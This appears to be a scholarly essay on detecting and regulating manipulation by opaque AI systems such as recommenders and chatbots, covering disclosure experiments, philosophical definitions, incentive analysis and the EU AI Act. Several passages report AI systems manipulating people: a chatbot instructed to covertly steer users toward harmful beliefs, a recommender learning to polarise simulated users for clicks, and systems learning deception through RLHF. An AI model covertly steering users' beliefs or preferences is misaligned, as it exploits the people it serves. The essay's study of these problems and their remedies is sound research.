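| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Told before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told afterwards, then chose again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

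Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still affected choices when it was disclosed. But the effect was about two fifths weaker when people knew about the default in advance. It was then statistically significant for only one of the five treatments, though still significant for the average. The choices were hypothetical, so people had little reason to think hard about whether the ticks had swayed them.

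*Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment on contributions to reducing carbon emissions. Some participants were told that a default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of these messages significantly changed its effect. An earlier version of the paper called the findings on the first message "somewhat inconclusive". Each comparison involved only a few hundred people, so the study could have missed a moderate weakening of the default's effect.

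A later meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people followed disclosed nudges more than undisclosed ones. But disclosure made no significant difference in the few studies that also had a group without any nudge. The evidence is also narrow, since 88% of the results concerned defaults and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

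A group that sees the message without the nudge matters because the message can influence people by itself. Suppose 50% of people donate with neither a default nor a message, 60% with the default alone, 60% with the message alone, and 65% with a default and a message disclosing it. The default then adds 10 points when people aren't told about it, but only 5 when they are. Without the message-only group, the message would seem to have strengthened the default. In *Transparency and nudging*, a review of this research, Michaelsen (2024) describes a study in which the message had its own effect, nominally larger than that of the default.

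Michaelsen also warns that telling people something doesn't guarantee that they become aware of it. In several studies, only about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about the disclosure. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed an undisclosed default, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out, so the message made only about a quarter of participants newly aware of it. Finding no change in behaviour in such studies is weak evidence about the effect of full awareness. In one experiment with real money, disclosure did weaken a default, and the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50%.

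Disclosure had a much larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful belief without revealing that aim. For 238 people, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels marked its manipulative replies from then on. They could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden aim it might serve. On a scale from 0 to 100, their beliefs moved 3.30 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.30 points for people who saw no disclosures. The difference was 12.1 points after adjusting for the topic of conversation (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

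The results may differ from those for defaults because people learned that the chatbot was working against them, while a default that favours comfort or lower emissions pushes towards something that many people already want. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways. The interface also disclosed the aim, the tactic and its likely psychological effect together, so the experiment can't show whether disclosing the aim alone would have been enough. All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we don't know from this study whether the same warnings would also lead people to reject good advice.

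The disclosures would be hard to reproduce for learned influence. Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to choose whether to use a tactic, and which one, and the interface displayed that choice. The researchers had first tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text. Its agreement with two human judges was barely above chance (0.010 to 0.106 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the judges agreed only moderately with each other (0.352 to 0.486). A recommender that has learned to exploit unfinished stories has no written plan to display. Its company could tell people the objective and the average effect, but this experiment didn't test a warning limited to those.

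### Whether people object

The counterfactual-disapproval test depends on whether people object to an influence. Experiments that record only choices can't settle this, because an influence can still work after disclosure on people who resent it, and people can resist an influence they don't mind. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (Gerver, Banerjee and John, 2024) reports that nudges work even on people who don't consent to them, but reduce those people's welfare.

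People who read descriptions of nudges in surveys generally find open ones more acceptable than hidden ones, according to Michaelsen. Disclosure seems to matter less when people make the choices themselves. Most studies of such choices found that telling people about a default didn't make them feel more manipulated, and one found a small increase. Timing may matter, since in two studies people thought worse of whoever had set the default when they learned about it only afterwards. The 2025 meta-analysis found no overall effect of disclosure on people's perceptions, reactions or intentions.

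People who saw disclosures about the manipulative chatbot were less inclined to believe that it had good intentions, and they rated its advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale). The disclosures also reduced their willingness to act on the advice, but by less than they lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. When the researchers later revealed the hidden aim to everyone, ratings of the advice fell in both groups, and on three of five questions they fell further among people who had seen no disclosures.

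Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion provoked a much louder reaction. The company ran it in January 2012, and the public learned of it when the paper appeared in June 2014. Many users were angry, and critics argued that accepting Facebook's terms of service was not informed consent to an experiment on people's moods.

The reaction shows that people can disapprove of an influence without knowing its mechanism or whether it affected them. For many, it was enough to know what Facebook had tried to find out and that the average effect was tiny. The reaction can't show whether disclosure would have weakened the effect, because the experiment was long over by then.

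It is harder to say what they disapproved of. Some objected to Facebook experimenting on people without asking, and others to a company adjusting people's feelings at all. Public anger also cannot show what share of the people in the experiment would have minded. Facebook's algorithm chose posts both before and after the experiment, with effects on mood that users knew nothing about. A company that watched the reaction could easily have concluded that Facebook's mistake was to measure such an effect and publish the result.

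## Definitions that do without awareness

The repaired awareness tests still depend on what users know, or on what they would say if they knew more. Other accounts of manipulation look instead at why a system's outputs were selected, what its training rewarded, or how people changed. These accounts could be very useful for opaque systems, because a company knows how it trained its recommender even if it can't explain individual recommendations.

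### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. One of his examples is Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, yet she resents the media and the left more after reading her feed. Another is Zaire, who works in online marketing and recognises the targeted adverts for baby products that appear as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She tries to ignore them, but begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

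A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that neither woman knows exactly how the posts or adverts affect her. But Klenk has another argument, which doesn't depend on those examples. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. Suppose a car salesman appeals to the pride of two customers and only one notices. He would then be manipulating only the other, although he did the same thing to both. Klenk thinks whether someone manipulates should depend on what he does, not on how lucky or alert his target is. Otherwise victims might seem partly to blame for not noticing, and teaching the public to spot manipulation could look like a complete solution.

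Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this result, because the salesman would then manipulate both customers. Klenk points out that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject this definition. It would also be hard to apply to a recommender, which may not be attempting to hide anything.

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. He first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), he replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care.

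Klenk's account is about why someone chose a method, so even a good argument can be manipulative. Klenk describes a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. The reward model in the 2025 persuasion experiments chose replies in a similar way. It picked whichever reply it predicted would change opinions most, and if that reply was full of accurate facts, this was because such replies tended to work. On Klenk's account, this way of choosing replies was manipulative whatever they contained. We can reach this verdict without knowing what caused the part of the persuasive effect that the number of claims doesn't explain.

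### Whether a learned policy can be indifferent

Indifference sounds like an attitude, and a recommender may not have attitudes. Klenk avoids this problem by looking at functions instead of intentions. A subscription that is openly hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers locked in, which explains its design even if no one at the company set out to trap anyone. Similarly, a recommender can have the function of keeping people watching. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which optimises for a goal with little constraint on the means. If it suggests an extremist video, it does not do so because the video would show the viewer a reason to watch it.

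Applying this account to the video app requires knowing that training selected the policy for watch time and that nothing in training favoured videos the viewer had good reason to watch. Someone could establish both from the company's records without discovering that unfinished stories keep people watching.

The company and its policy can differ in this respect. Suppose the managers want to show people worthwhile videos and believe that watch time measures how worthwhile a video is. They aren't indifferent to viewers' reasons, but their policy is, because it would recommend a worthless video just as readily if people watched it for as long. Conversely, a company that cares only about sales might train a chatbot to give explanations that independent teachers rate as clear and sound, because good explanations sell. Training would then select replies for something close to revealing reasons,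 although the company would drop this approach if it stopped making money.

It therefore seems best to judge the policy by what training selected for, and the company by its reasons for choosing that training. Judging the policy this way shows that users face an indifferent influence, but whether anyone is to blame depends on what the people who built and deployed the policy cared about and could have checked.

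Klenk suggests testing for indifference with a counterfactual about designers. If the makers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have sent users push messages even if these had revealed no reasons to be mindful, that points to manipulation by his definition, because the reasons made no difference to the choice. (The paper instead attaches this verdict to the case where they would not have sent the messages, apparently by mistake.) Engineers could run a similar test on a recommender by taking pairs of videos with the same predicted watch time, where one gives the viewer a much better reason to watch, and checking whether the recommender favours it. But someone would have to judge the reasons, and Klenk acknowledges that he still needs to specify what revealing reasons involves.

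In 2021 Klenk also suggested that machines might be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them. He wrote that most AI systems couldn't comprehend causality, let alone how one thing can be a reason for another. This argument is weaker now that chatbots discuss causes and reasons fluently. But a chatbot that can recognise a good reason may still give a bad one if training rewarded it only for approval. In that case the problem is the training objective, which developers can change.

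### Reading an incentive from a diagram

Another approach is to ask what a system could gain by changing people. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse this in *Agent Incentives* with a causal influence diagram, which has three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the system's choices, utility nodes are quantities that training pushes up, and structure nodes are the other things that matter, such as a user's opinions. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, and an arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe when it chooses.

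A simple diagram of the video app would have tonight's video as the decision and the minutes watched over the next ten nights as the utility. An arrow would run directly from the first to the second, because tonight's video affects how long the viewer watches tonight. Her habit of following serials would be a structure node. Tonight's video can affect that habit, and the habit affects how long she watches on later nights, so there is also an indirect path:

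tonight's video → her habit → minutes watched

A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can change its score by influencing that thing. The diagram allows such an incentive over the habit exactly when it contains a path from the decision through the habit to the utility.

Whether the incentive really exists depends on the numbers. In the earlier example, the film earns 200 minutes over ten nights, or 20 a night, while the serial earns 240, with 15 tonight and 25 on each later night. So the best policy shows the serial. Now imagine that she watches the serial tonight, but her habit develops as if she had watched the film. The total would be

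15 + 9 × 20 = 195 minutes

The system gains 45 minutes (240 minus 195) through her habit, so it has an instrumental control incentive over the habit. If the total had stayed at 240, the habit would not have affected the score, and the system would have had no such incentive despite the arrows.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show why a recommender's diagram should include opinions that its data doesn't record. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. The diagram therefore needs a node for each user's interests. Reading articles can change those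 interests, so it also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, which in turn affect their clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans don't try to model how recommendations change people's interests. The arrow means only that recommendations can change them. An analyst could therefore draw the diagram for the video app if she knew its objective, the period its score covers, that videos can change habits, and that habits affect viewing. She wouldn't need to know which tactics the policy had learned.

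Whoever draws the diagram would still have to choose its nodes, and Carroll and colleagues warn that the right ones may be ambiguous or counterintuitive. If the diagram had a node for habits but none for loneliness, it would not show an incentive to make people lonely.

### From an incentive to behaviour

A system can have an incentive without acting on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intention, which is about why a system chose its policy. An instrumental control incentive is about whether the best possible policies would gain or lose by controlling something.

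Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make from the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. The definition is precise, but a company can't train its recommender in such a world. It could train one on simulated users, but whether the recommender counted as exploiting tampering would then depend on how well the simulation captured real users' psychology.

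Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five simulated users, ranging from "strong left" to "strong right". It made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its reward depended on clicks. The researchers built in one psychological effect: seeing articles from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from her own.

The recommender learned to exploit this effect with every user except the centrist. It used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to find out what the left-wing users liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before returning to left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on.

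A rough calculation shows why this can pay. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Thirty left-wing articles would earn about 12 clicks. The simulation capped the chance of a click at 75%. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach that cap, the recommender could expect

8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks

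The number eight is invented for this illustration. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarising effect in their simulation, basing it on studies of social media users, so the result isn't evidence that real recommenders polarise people in this way. It does show that a standard learning method can find and exploit such an effect without anyone describing it to the program. The researchers could easily recognise the tactic because they had created the weakness it exploited.

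Incentives are more useful for deciding which systems to investigate than for deciding which ones manipulate, because the diagram of almost any system scored on how people respond to it will include a path through their minds. Even a weather app scored on return visits has an incentive to earn its users' trust.

### Change compared with inaction

One could instead ignore what the system was trained to do and measure how people change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence in this way. They represent a person at each moment by a cognitive state, θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she evaluates what the system does. Her states over time form a trajectory: θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. A policy influences her if

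P(trajectory | policy) ≠ P(trajectory | inaction)

The probabilities of the ways she might change differ from what they would be if the system always did nothing.

Suppose researchers ask viewers in January and again in June whether they prefer films or serials. They randomly assign half the viewers to use the video app's recommender and half to go without it, and get these results.

| January → June | Without the recommender | With the recommender |
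|---|---|---|
| Films → films | 40% | 25% |
| Films → serials | 10% | 25% |
| Serials → films | 10% | 25% |
| Serials → serials | 40% | 25% |

In both groups, 50% of viewers prefer films in January and the share is still 50% in June, so ordinary opinion polls would find no difference. But 50% of viewers with the recommender changed their preference, compared with 20% of those without it, so the recommender influenced viewers. Comparing how individual viewers' preferences change over time can reveal the kind of influence that Lanzetti and colleagues modelled, though it can't show which viewers switched because of the recommender.

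To apply this definition, researchers don't need to know the objective, the policy's rule or the mechanism of influence, but they do need to measure preferences and make a comparison with inaction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues assume for their analysis that people's preferences and the ways they change are known, but say that in practice someone would have to learn them. They also acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define for a real system, and conclude that developers should be more cautious about influence when it is.

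The comparison can also be with a policy considered safe, rather than with inaction. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) proposes using past data to predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences before a company deploys it. The company would then train the recommender to stay close to this "safe policy", within a range of behaviour that its designers believe is harmless. According to the paper, recommenders trained this way still engaged users but avoided shifts such as making them more predictable. A company could use this method in practice, but somebody has to decide which policy is safe.

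No such definition by itself distinguishes good influence from bad. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and values his first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them would have an incentive to convert him, because the total is positive from the third exposure on. Converting him seems plainly wrong, but the paper points out that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, a teenager might hate her first violin lesson and then come to love playing.

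### Removing the reward for steering people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to change what a system learns so that it has no incentive to steer certain parts of a person, which they call delicate states. A state is delicate if it is hard to say what its value should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are an example. Designers might not be able to say which beliefs a news app should promote, and might think it wrong to try. The method doesn't require them to choose, because it only stops the app from earning reward by changing beliefs.

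The designers first name the delicate states and choose a default action. In the video app, the delicate state might be the viewer's habit of following serials, and the default action might be showing a stand-alone film. Training then scores every other action as if the delicate states had developed as they would have after the default.

| Tonight's video | Ordinary score | Score with her habit held as it would be after the film |
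|---|---|---|
| Film | 20 + 9 × 20 = 200 | 20 + 9 × 20 = 200 |
| Serial | 15 + 9 × 25 = 240 | 15 + 9 × 20 = 195 |

The recommender learns to show the serial when trained on the ordinary score. The path-specific score gives it no credit for the habit, so it learns to show the film instead.

This removes the recommender's incentive to influence her, but it may still do so. If the first episode kept her for 22 minutes instead of 15, the serial would score 22 + 9 × 20 = 202, and the recommender would show it. She would then develop the habit as a side effect. Farquhar and his co-authors therefore require delicate states to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesise that political beliefs are fairly stable, and note that nobody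 yet knows how to prove that a system is stable. A habit of watching serials late at night could easily be less stable than political beliefs.

The method also needs some of the knowledge that opacity removes. To calculate the 195 minutes, the company must predict how long someone would watch if she saw the serial tonight but developed the habits of someone who saw the film, and no experiment can produce such a viewer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects, except over a single step. The company would therefore need a causal model of its viewers, and it may not be able to build a good one if it doesn't know why they keep watching.

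A bigger problem for learned influence is that designers must name the delicate states in advance. They might list political beliefs, mood and late-night habits but miss the grief of a widower who watches for longer when a presenter looks like his late wife, and the recommender could still exploit that grief. Listing everything in a viewer's mind wouldn't solve this, because the app gains viewing time only when people want to watch. A recommender that got no credit for anything that worked through the viewer's mind would have almost nothing to learn.

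### A tutor that is meant to change beliefs

The maths program's objective is to raise students' marks. It is a good test of these accounts because it would be useless if it didn't change what students believe.

| Account | Result for the maths program | What would separate it from the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulative, if training selected only for marks | Selecting exercises that show students why an answer is right |
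| Incentives | Has an incentive to change students' beliefs | A judgement that students should learn maths |
| Change compared with inaction | Influences students, if it works | The same judgement |
| Path-specific objectives | Gets no credit for teaching, if all beliefs are delicate | Leaving mathematical beliefs off the list |

Klenk could accept the first result. He doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents influence young children without trying to show them reasons. He also accepts that his account makes a great many economic interactions manipulative, because sellers seldom aim to reveal buyers' reasons. His position is consistent, but it means that calling the maths program manipulative is little help in deciding whether a school should use it.

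His account suggests a way to improve the program. If students can raise their marks either by memorising tricks or by understanding why the methods work, a program trained on marks alone would use whichever was faster. If the school also rewarded it when students could justify their answers, training would select for exercises that gave them reasons, and the program would no longer be indifferent. Nobody would need to ask the students for approval, but someone would have to judge their justifications. Influence that reveals no reasons can still be welcome, and a viewer might be glad of an app that dimmed her screen at eleven to make her sleepy.

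The other accounts need another way to distinguish the tutor from the video app. Carroll and colleagues argue that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more maths. They suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But they note that a platform may profit from ignoring the answers, and that respecting some of the preferences people express may be unethical.

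A system that follows a person's later answers can earn approval by changing that person, as with Bob. Following the person's earlier answers can also cause harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot might keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. The paper compares eight objectives for such cases and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

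One of the eight, which the researchers propose themselves, allows influence that is unambiguously desirable. A policy meets this standard if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state that she could reach:

expected value of the policy, judged from θ ≥ expected value of inaction, judged from θ, for every θ

The maths program would pass if a student would be glad of it both before and after learning fractions. The conspiracy recommender would fail because Bob's original self would object. But the standard gives a veto to every self the system could produce, including those it could produce only by treating the user badly. If the maths program could turn a student into someone who hated school, that possible self could veto ordinary teaching. The researchers acknowledge that in some settings, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

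The incentive and baseline accounts can therefore detect or predict influence without reference to awareness, but they still need approval, or some other standard of value, to separate good changes from bad. Designers who use path-specific objectives make that judgement in advance, when they decide what to count as delicate. Klenk's account defines manipulation in terms of reasons instead of approval, but it needs a further standard to determine when manipulation is wrong.

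If approval becomes the standard, what people know when they give it matters again. Suppose a student approves of the maths program because her marks have gone up. If the program raised them partly by keeping her anxious, and nobody has noticed, her approval doesn't cover being kept anxious.

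## How European law treats influence that nobody understands

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright, and has applied since 2 February 2025. A company may not sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
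- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out its reading of the ban in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. It approved this text in February 2025 and formally adopted guidelines that July. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively. The Commission favours a narrow reading, partly because the ban carries the Act's highest fines.

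None of the four conditions mentions a mechanism, but an authority might struggle to prove some of them against the video app without knowing how its recommender keeps people watching.

### What "subliminal" covers

The Act doesn't define "subliminal". In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect behaviour but too faint or brief for the person to notice, like the carrots in Bovens's example. The video app's serials are not subliminal in this sense, because viewers can see them.

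Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the Commission's 2021 draft because the only manipulation it banned was subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. Cohen argued that the draft targeted hidden content, whereas influence becomes manipulative when its intent is hidden. In her example, a tobacco company pays social media influencers to include its products in their posts so that more teenagers will smoke. The teenagers see the products but don't know the company's aim. She thinks machine learning is dangerous mainly because it can find and exploit each person's weaknesses, which it can do without hidden images.

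Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, proposed keeping the word "subliminal" but defining it broadly. Under their definition, a technique is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence her, of how it works, or of its effects on her decisions, values or beliefs. Their examples include recommenders that exploit outrage, and Uber telling drivers how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target to discourage them from finishing their shifts. They add that the narrow definition is less scientific than it sounds, because one person may notice a stimulus that another misses, and the same person may miss it when tired. Huawei funded the paper, but the proposal would widen the ban. Franklin and colleagues also prefer the broad definition.

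The legal argument for the broad reading relied on a recital, an explanatory passage that judges can use to interpret a law. The draft recital mentioned "other subliminal techniques" that impair people's choices in ways they are not aware of. The final recital instead applies this description to manipulative and deceptive techniques, which lawmakers had by then added to the ban. This removed the best textual argument for the broad reading, but also made that reading much less necessary, because the ban now covered those techniques.

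Even so, the European Commission adopted almost the same definition in its guidelines. A subliminal technique must be able to influence people who remain unaware "of such influence, how it works, or its effects" on their decisions or opinions. Most of the Commission's examples are narrower, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds. Drawing someone's attention away from something and altering their sense of time are the two broader examples.

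If the "or" in this definition means it is enough that people don't know how the influence works, then both the video app and the maths program use subliminal techniques. This is the trivial outcome again, and the other conditions would have to distinguish them. Bermúdez and colleagues try to avoid this outcome by also asking whether a technique significantly reduces a person's capacity to act on her own values, and whether it raises the risk of harm.

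The dispute still matters because the word "purposefully" qualifies manipulative techniques but not subliminal ones. On the broad reading, an authority could treat the video app's tactic as subliminal without having to show that the tactic had any purpose.

### Techniques that nobody intended

The European Commission says that the ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. It reads the phrase to include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. A system may learn to manipulate from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, a possibility for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. It may also learn to manipulate because manipulative answers win approval in RLHF, or to deceive because deception improves its performance. The video app's company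 therefore couldn't defend itself merely by showing that no engineer had planned to exploit unfinished stories.

The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely, but it doesn't define "incidental" exactly. Franklin and colleagues call manipulation incidental when it happens by chance and intentional when it follows a systematic pattern. On this view the app's use of unfinished stories isn't incidental, because training selected for it. The company could reply that the tactic was a side effect of training for watch time, but then the Commission's own examples of learned manipulation would be incidental too, because they are also side effects of training for something else.

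When authorities assess a company's precautions, they apply something like the reasonable-effort standard. They are to consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the significant harm. It is easier to show that a company could have foreseen the harm than that it could have foreseen the tactic. For example, a company that trains an app to keep people watching can foresee that some of them will sleep less.

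### Whether viewers could make an informed decision

According to the European Commission, to make an informed decision people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system might affect their behaviour. They don't need to know how it produces those effects. This standard is close to the repaired awareness test based on objectives and measured effects.

Franklin and colleagues list four requirements for an informed decision: comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. The fourth could make the mechanism relevant again, if understanding an influence means knowing how it works. The third would make the condition about informed decisions redundant for manipulative techniques, because any decision they affected would count as uninformed.

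An experiment that finds longer viewing doesn't show that anyone's ability to decide was impaired, since people also watch longer when the videos are better. Researchers could test this better by asking viewers beforehand when they mean to stop. Suppose viewers are randomly assigned to either a newest-first list or the recommender, and on average those with the list watch 15 minutes past their planned time, while those with the recommender watch 45 minutes past it. This would be decent evidence that the recommender makes it harder for people to act on their own plans, even if nobody knew how. It wouldn't be conclusive, because some people may happily change their plans when they find something good.

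The ban also applies only if people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and nobody can observe what a single viewer would have done otherwise. The Commission borrows a test from consumer law to solve this. When a system affects a group, authorities ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of its average member. They don't have to prove that it changed any particular decision or affected a certain percentage of people, so they could make their case without finding out when the nurse would have gone to bed without the app.

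This works less well for personalised influence. A recommender might have little effect on the average viewer but exploit a widower's grief. In such cases the Commission allows authorities to examine specific individuals, but the authorities then need evidence of what the system did to those people.

### Significant harm

The Commission mentions harms that fit the video app well, including addictive behaviour and insomnia caused by addictive design. Harm can also build up, since *Recital 29* of the Act includes harms that accumulate over time. Suppose the app costs night-shift workers 40 minutes of sleep every night. Over a year each of them loses

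40 × 365 / 60 ≈ 243 hours

which an authority could plausibly call significant, especially if it found effects on their health.

Population-level influence is much harder to bring under the ban. The European Commission considers the number of people affected when judging how severe a harm is, but says that "the individual effects should be always material and significant". The feed that raised subscriptions from 10.0% to 10.4% produced 4,000 extra subscriptions among a million users. If each subscription costs €60 a year, users together pay €240,000 more a year, but nobody loses more than €60. Because each person's loss is so small, the feed would probably fall outside the ban.

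Cohen made a related objection to the 2021 draft, which covered only physical and psychological harm. Cohen argued that widespread manipulation of voters could damage democracy without harming any voter in either way. The final Act includes financial harm and harm to groups, but much of this objection still applies because the Commission insists on significant effects on individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that political targeting based on profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm.

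Franklin and colleagues object that the ban covers behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what people want now and affect their behaviour only much later. The Commission counts effects on how people form opinions and beliefs as part of impaired decision-making, but these effects must still lead to a decision or behaviour that causes significant harm. If the video app gradually led people to prefer serials and no harm followed, the ban would not apply.

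### Where a case against the video app would fail

Suppose an authority has the company's training records and a good experiment showing that the recommender costs night-shift workers 40 minutes of sleep.

| What the authority must show | What could establish it | Is a known mechanism needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal technique | A stimulus people don't perceive or, on the broad reading, evidence that they don't know how the influence works | No |
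| A purposefully manipulative technique | A description of the tactic, and evidence of what training selected for | At least the tactic |
| A deceptive technique | False or misleading content | No |
| Objective or effect | Training records or an experiment | No |
| An impaired informed decision | Evidence about what people knew, planned and could resist | Not always |
| Significant harm | Measurements of sleep, health or money | No |
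| A causal link from the technique to the harm | An experiment that varies the technique | At least the tactic |

The case would most likely fail on causation. The experiment compared the whole recommender with a newest-first list, so it shows that the recommender reduces sleep. But the ban requires the harm to come from a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The company could say that viewers stayed up because the recommender found videos they liked, and this experiment couldn't rule that out.

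If investigators suspected that unfinished stories were keeping viewers awake, they could hold back the next episode until morning for a random half of viewers. If those viewers recovered most of their lost sleep, the authority would have good evidence against the tactic, even if psychologists still couldn't explain why unfinished stories keep people watching. Investigators can't run this test if nobody has identified a tactic to remove.

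An authority might instead argue that the manipulative technique is training a recommender to maximise watch time by any means. It could then compare the recommender with one trained on a different objective, such as how viewers rate their evening the next day, and would not need to find the tactic. But this argument would make a very common business practice count as a manipulative technique, which a court that read the ban narrowly would be reluctant to accept.

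Cohen expected causation to be hard to prove when a system can't be explained. The European Commission accepts that a system's opacity "may affect the conclusion" about causation, but doesn't say in which direction. A court could dismiss the case for lack of proof, or it could decide that a company shouldn't benefit from being unable to explain its own product. The Commission requires only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, which makes the second outcome somewhat more realistic than it would be under a stricter standard.

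### What "main parameters" can mean

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the article applies only where data protection law doesn't, and how it relates to the AI Act's ban still needs to be clarified. The article is also better suited to confusing cancellation forms than to rankings that a recommender has learned.

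Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must say which criteria matter most in choosing what a user sees, and why some matter more than others. They must also describe any options users have to change the parameters.

This is easiest to apply to a formula whose coefficients somebody chose, like the one X published. The video app has no such formula. Publishing its model's billion weights, which engineers call parameters, would not explain the ranking in plain language. The company could instead list the inputs that affect the ranking most, such as viewing history and time of day, and add that the recommender uses them because they help to predict watch time. It could measure each input's importance by changing that input alone and counting how often the top video changes.

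Such a list could be accurate and still omit the tactic. Suppose the time of night changes the top video for 60% of people in the middle of a serial, who make up 5% of viewers at any moment, and for nobody else. On average it changes the top video for

0.05 × 0.60 = 3%

of viewers, so the company could reasonably leave it off a list of main parameters. Yet for the people it affects, it may matter more than anything else on the list.

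A more useful statement would begin with the objective: "We trained this system to increase the time you spend watching." The objective explains why each input has the importance it does. There is a good argument that Article 27 requires this sentence, because it requires reasons for the criteria's relative importance. This isn't obvious, though, because the objective is what training increased, not a criterion that the finished policy applies to a video. Even with this sentence, viewers would learn the app's purpose but not how it affects them.

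### Assessing the risk to a whole population

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their recommenders, every year. These risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks. These duties don't depend on what an individual user can understand.

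This suits population-level influence much better than a notice on each viewer's screen. If the video app had 45 million users and reduced their sleep by an average of four minutes a night, they would lose three million hours of sleep every night. Four minutes would probably not count as significant harm to anyone under the AI Act, but the company could measure the average loss, and a regulator could ask what the company had done to reduce it. Even without being able to explain the effect, the company could turn off autoplay after midnight, or stop rewarding the recommender for late viewing, and then measure sleep again.

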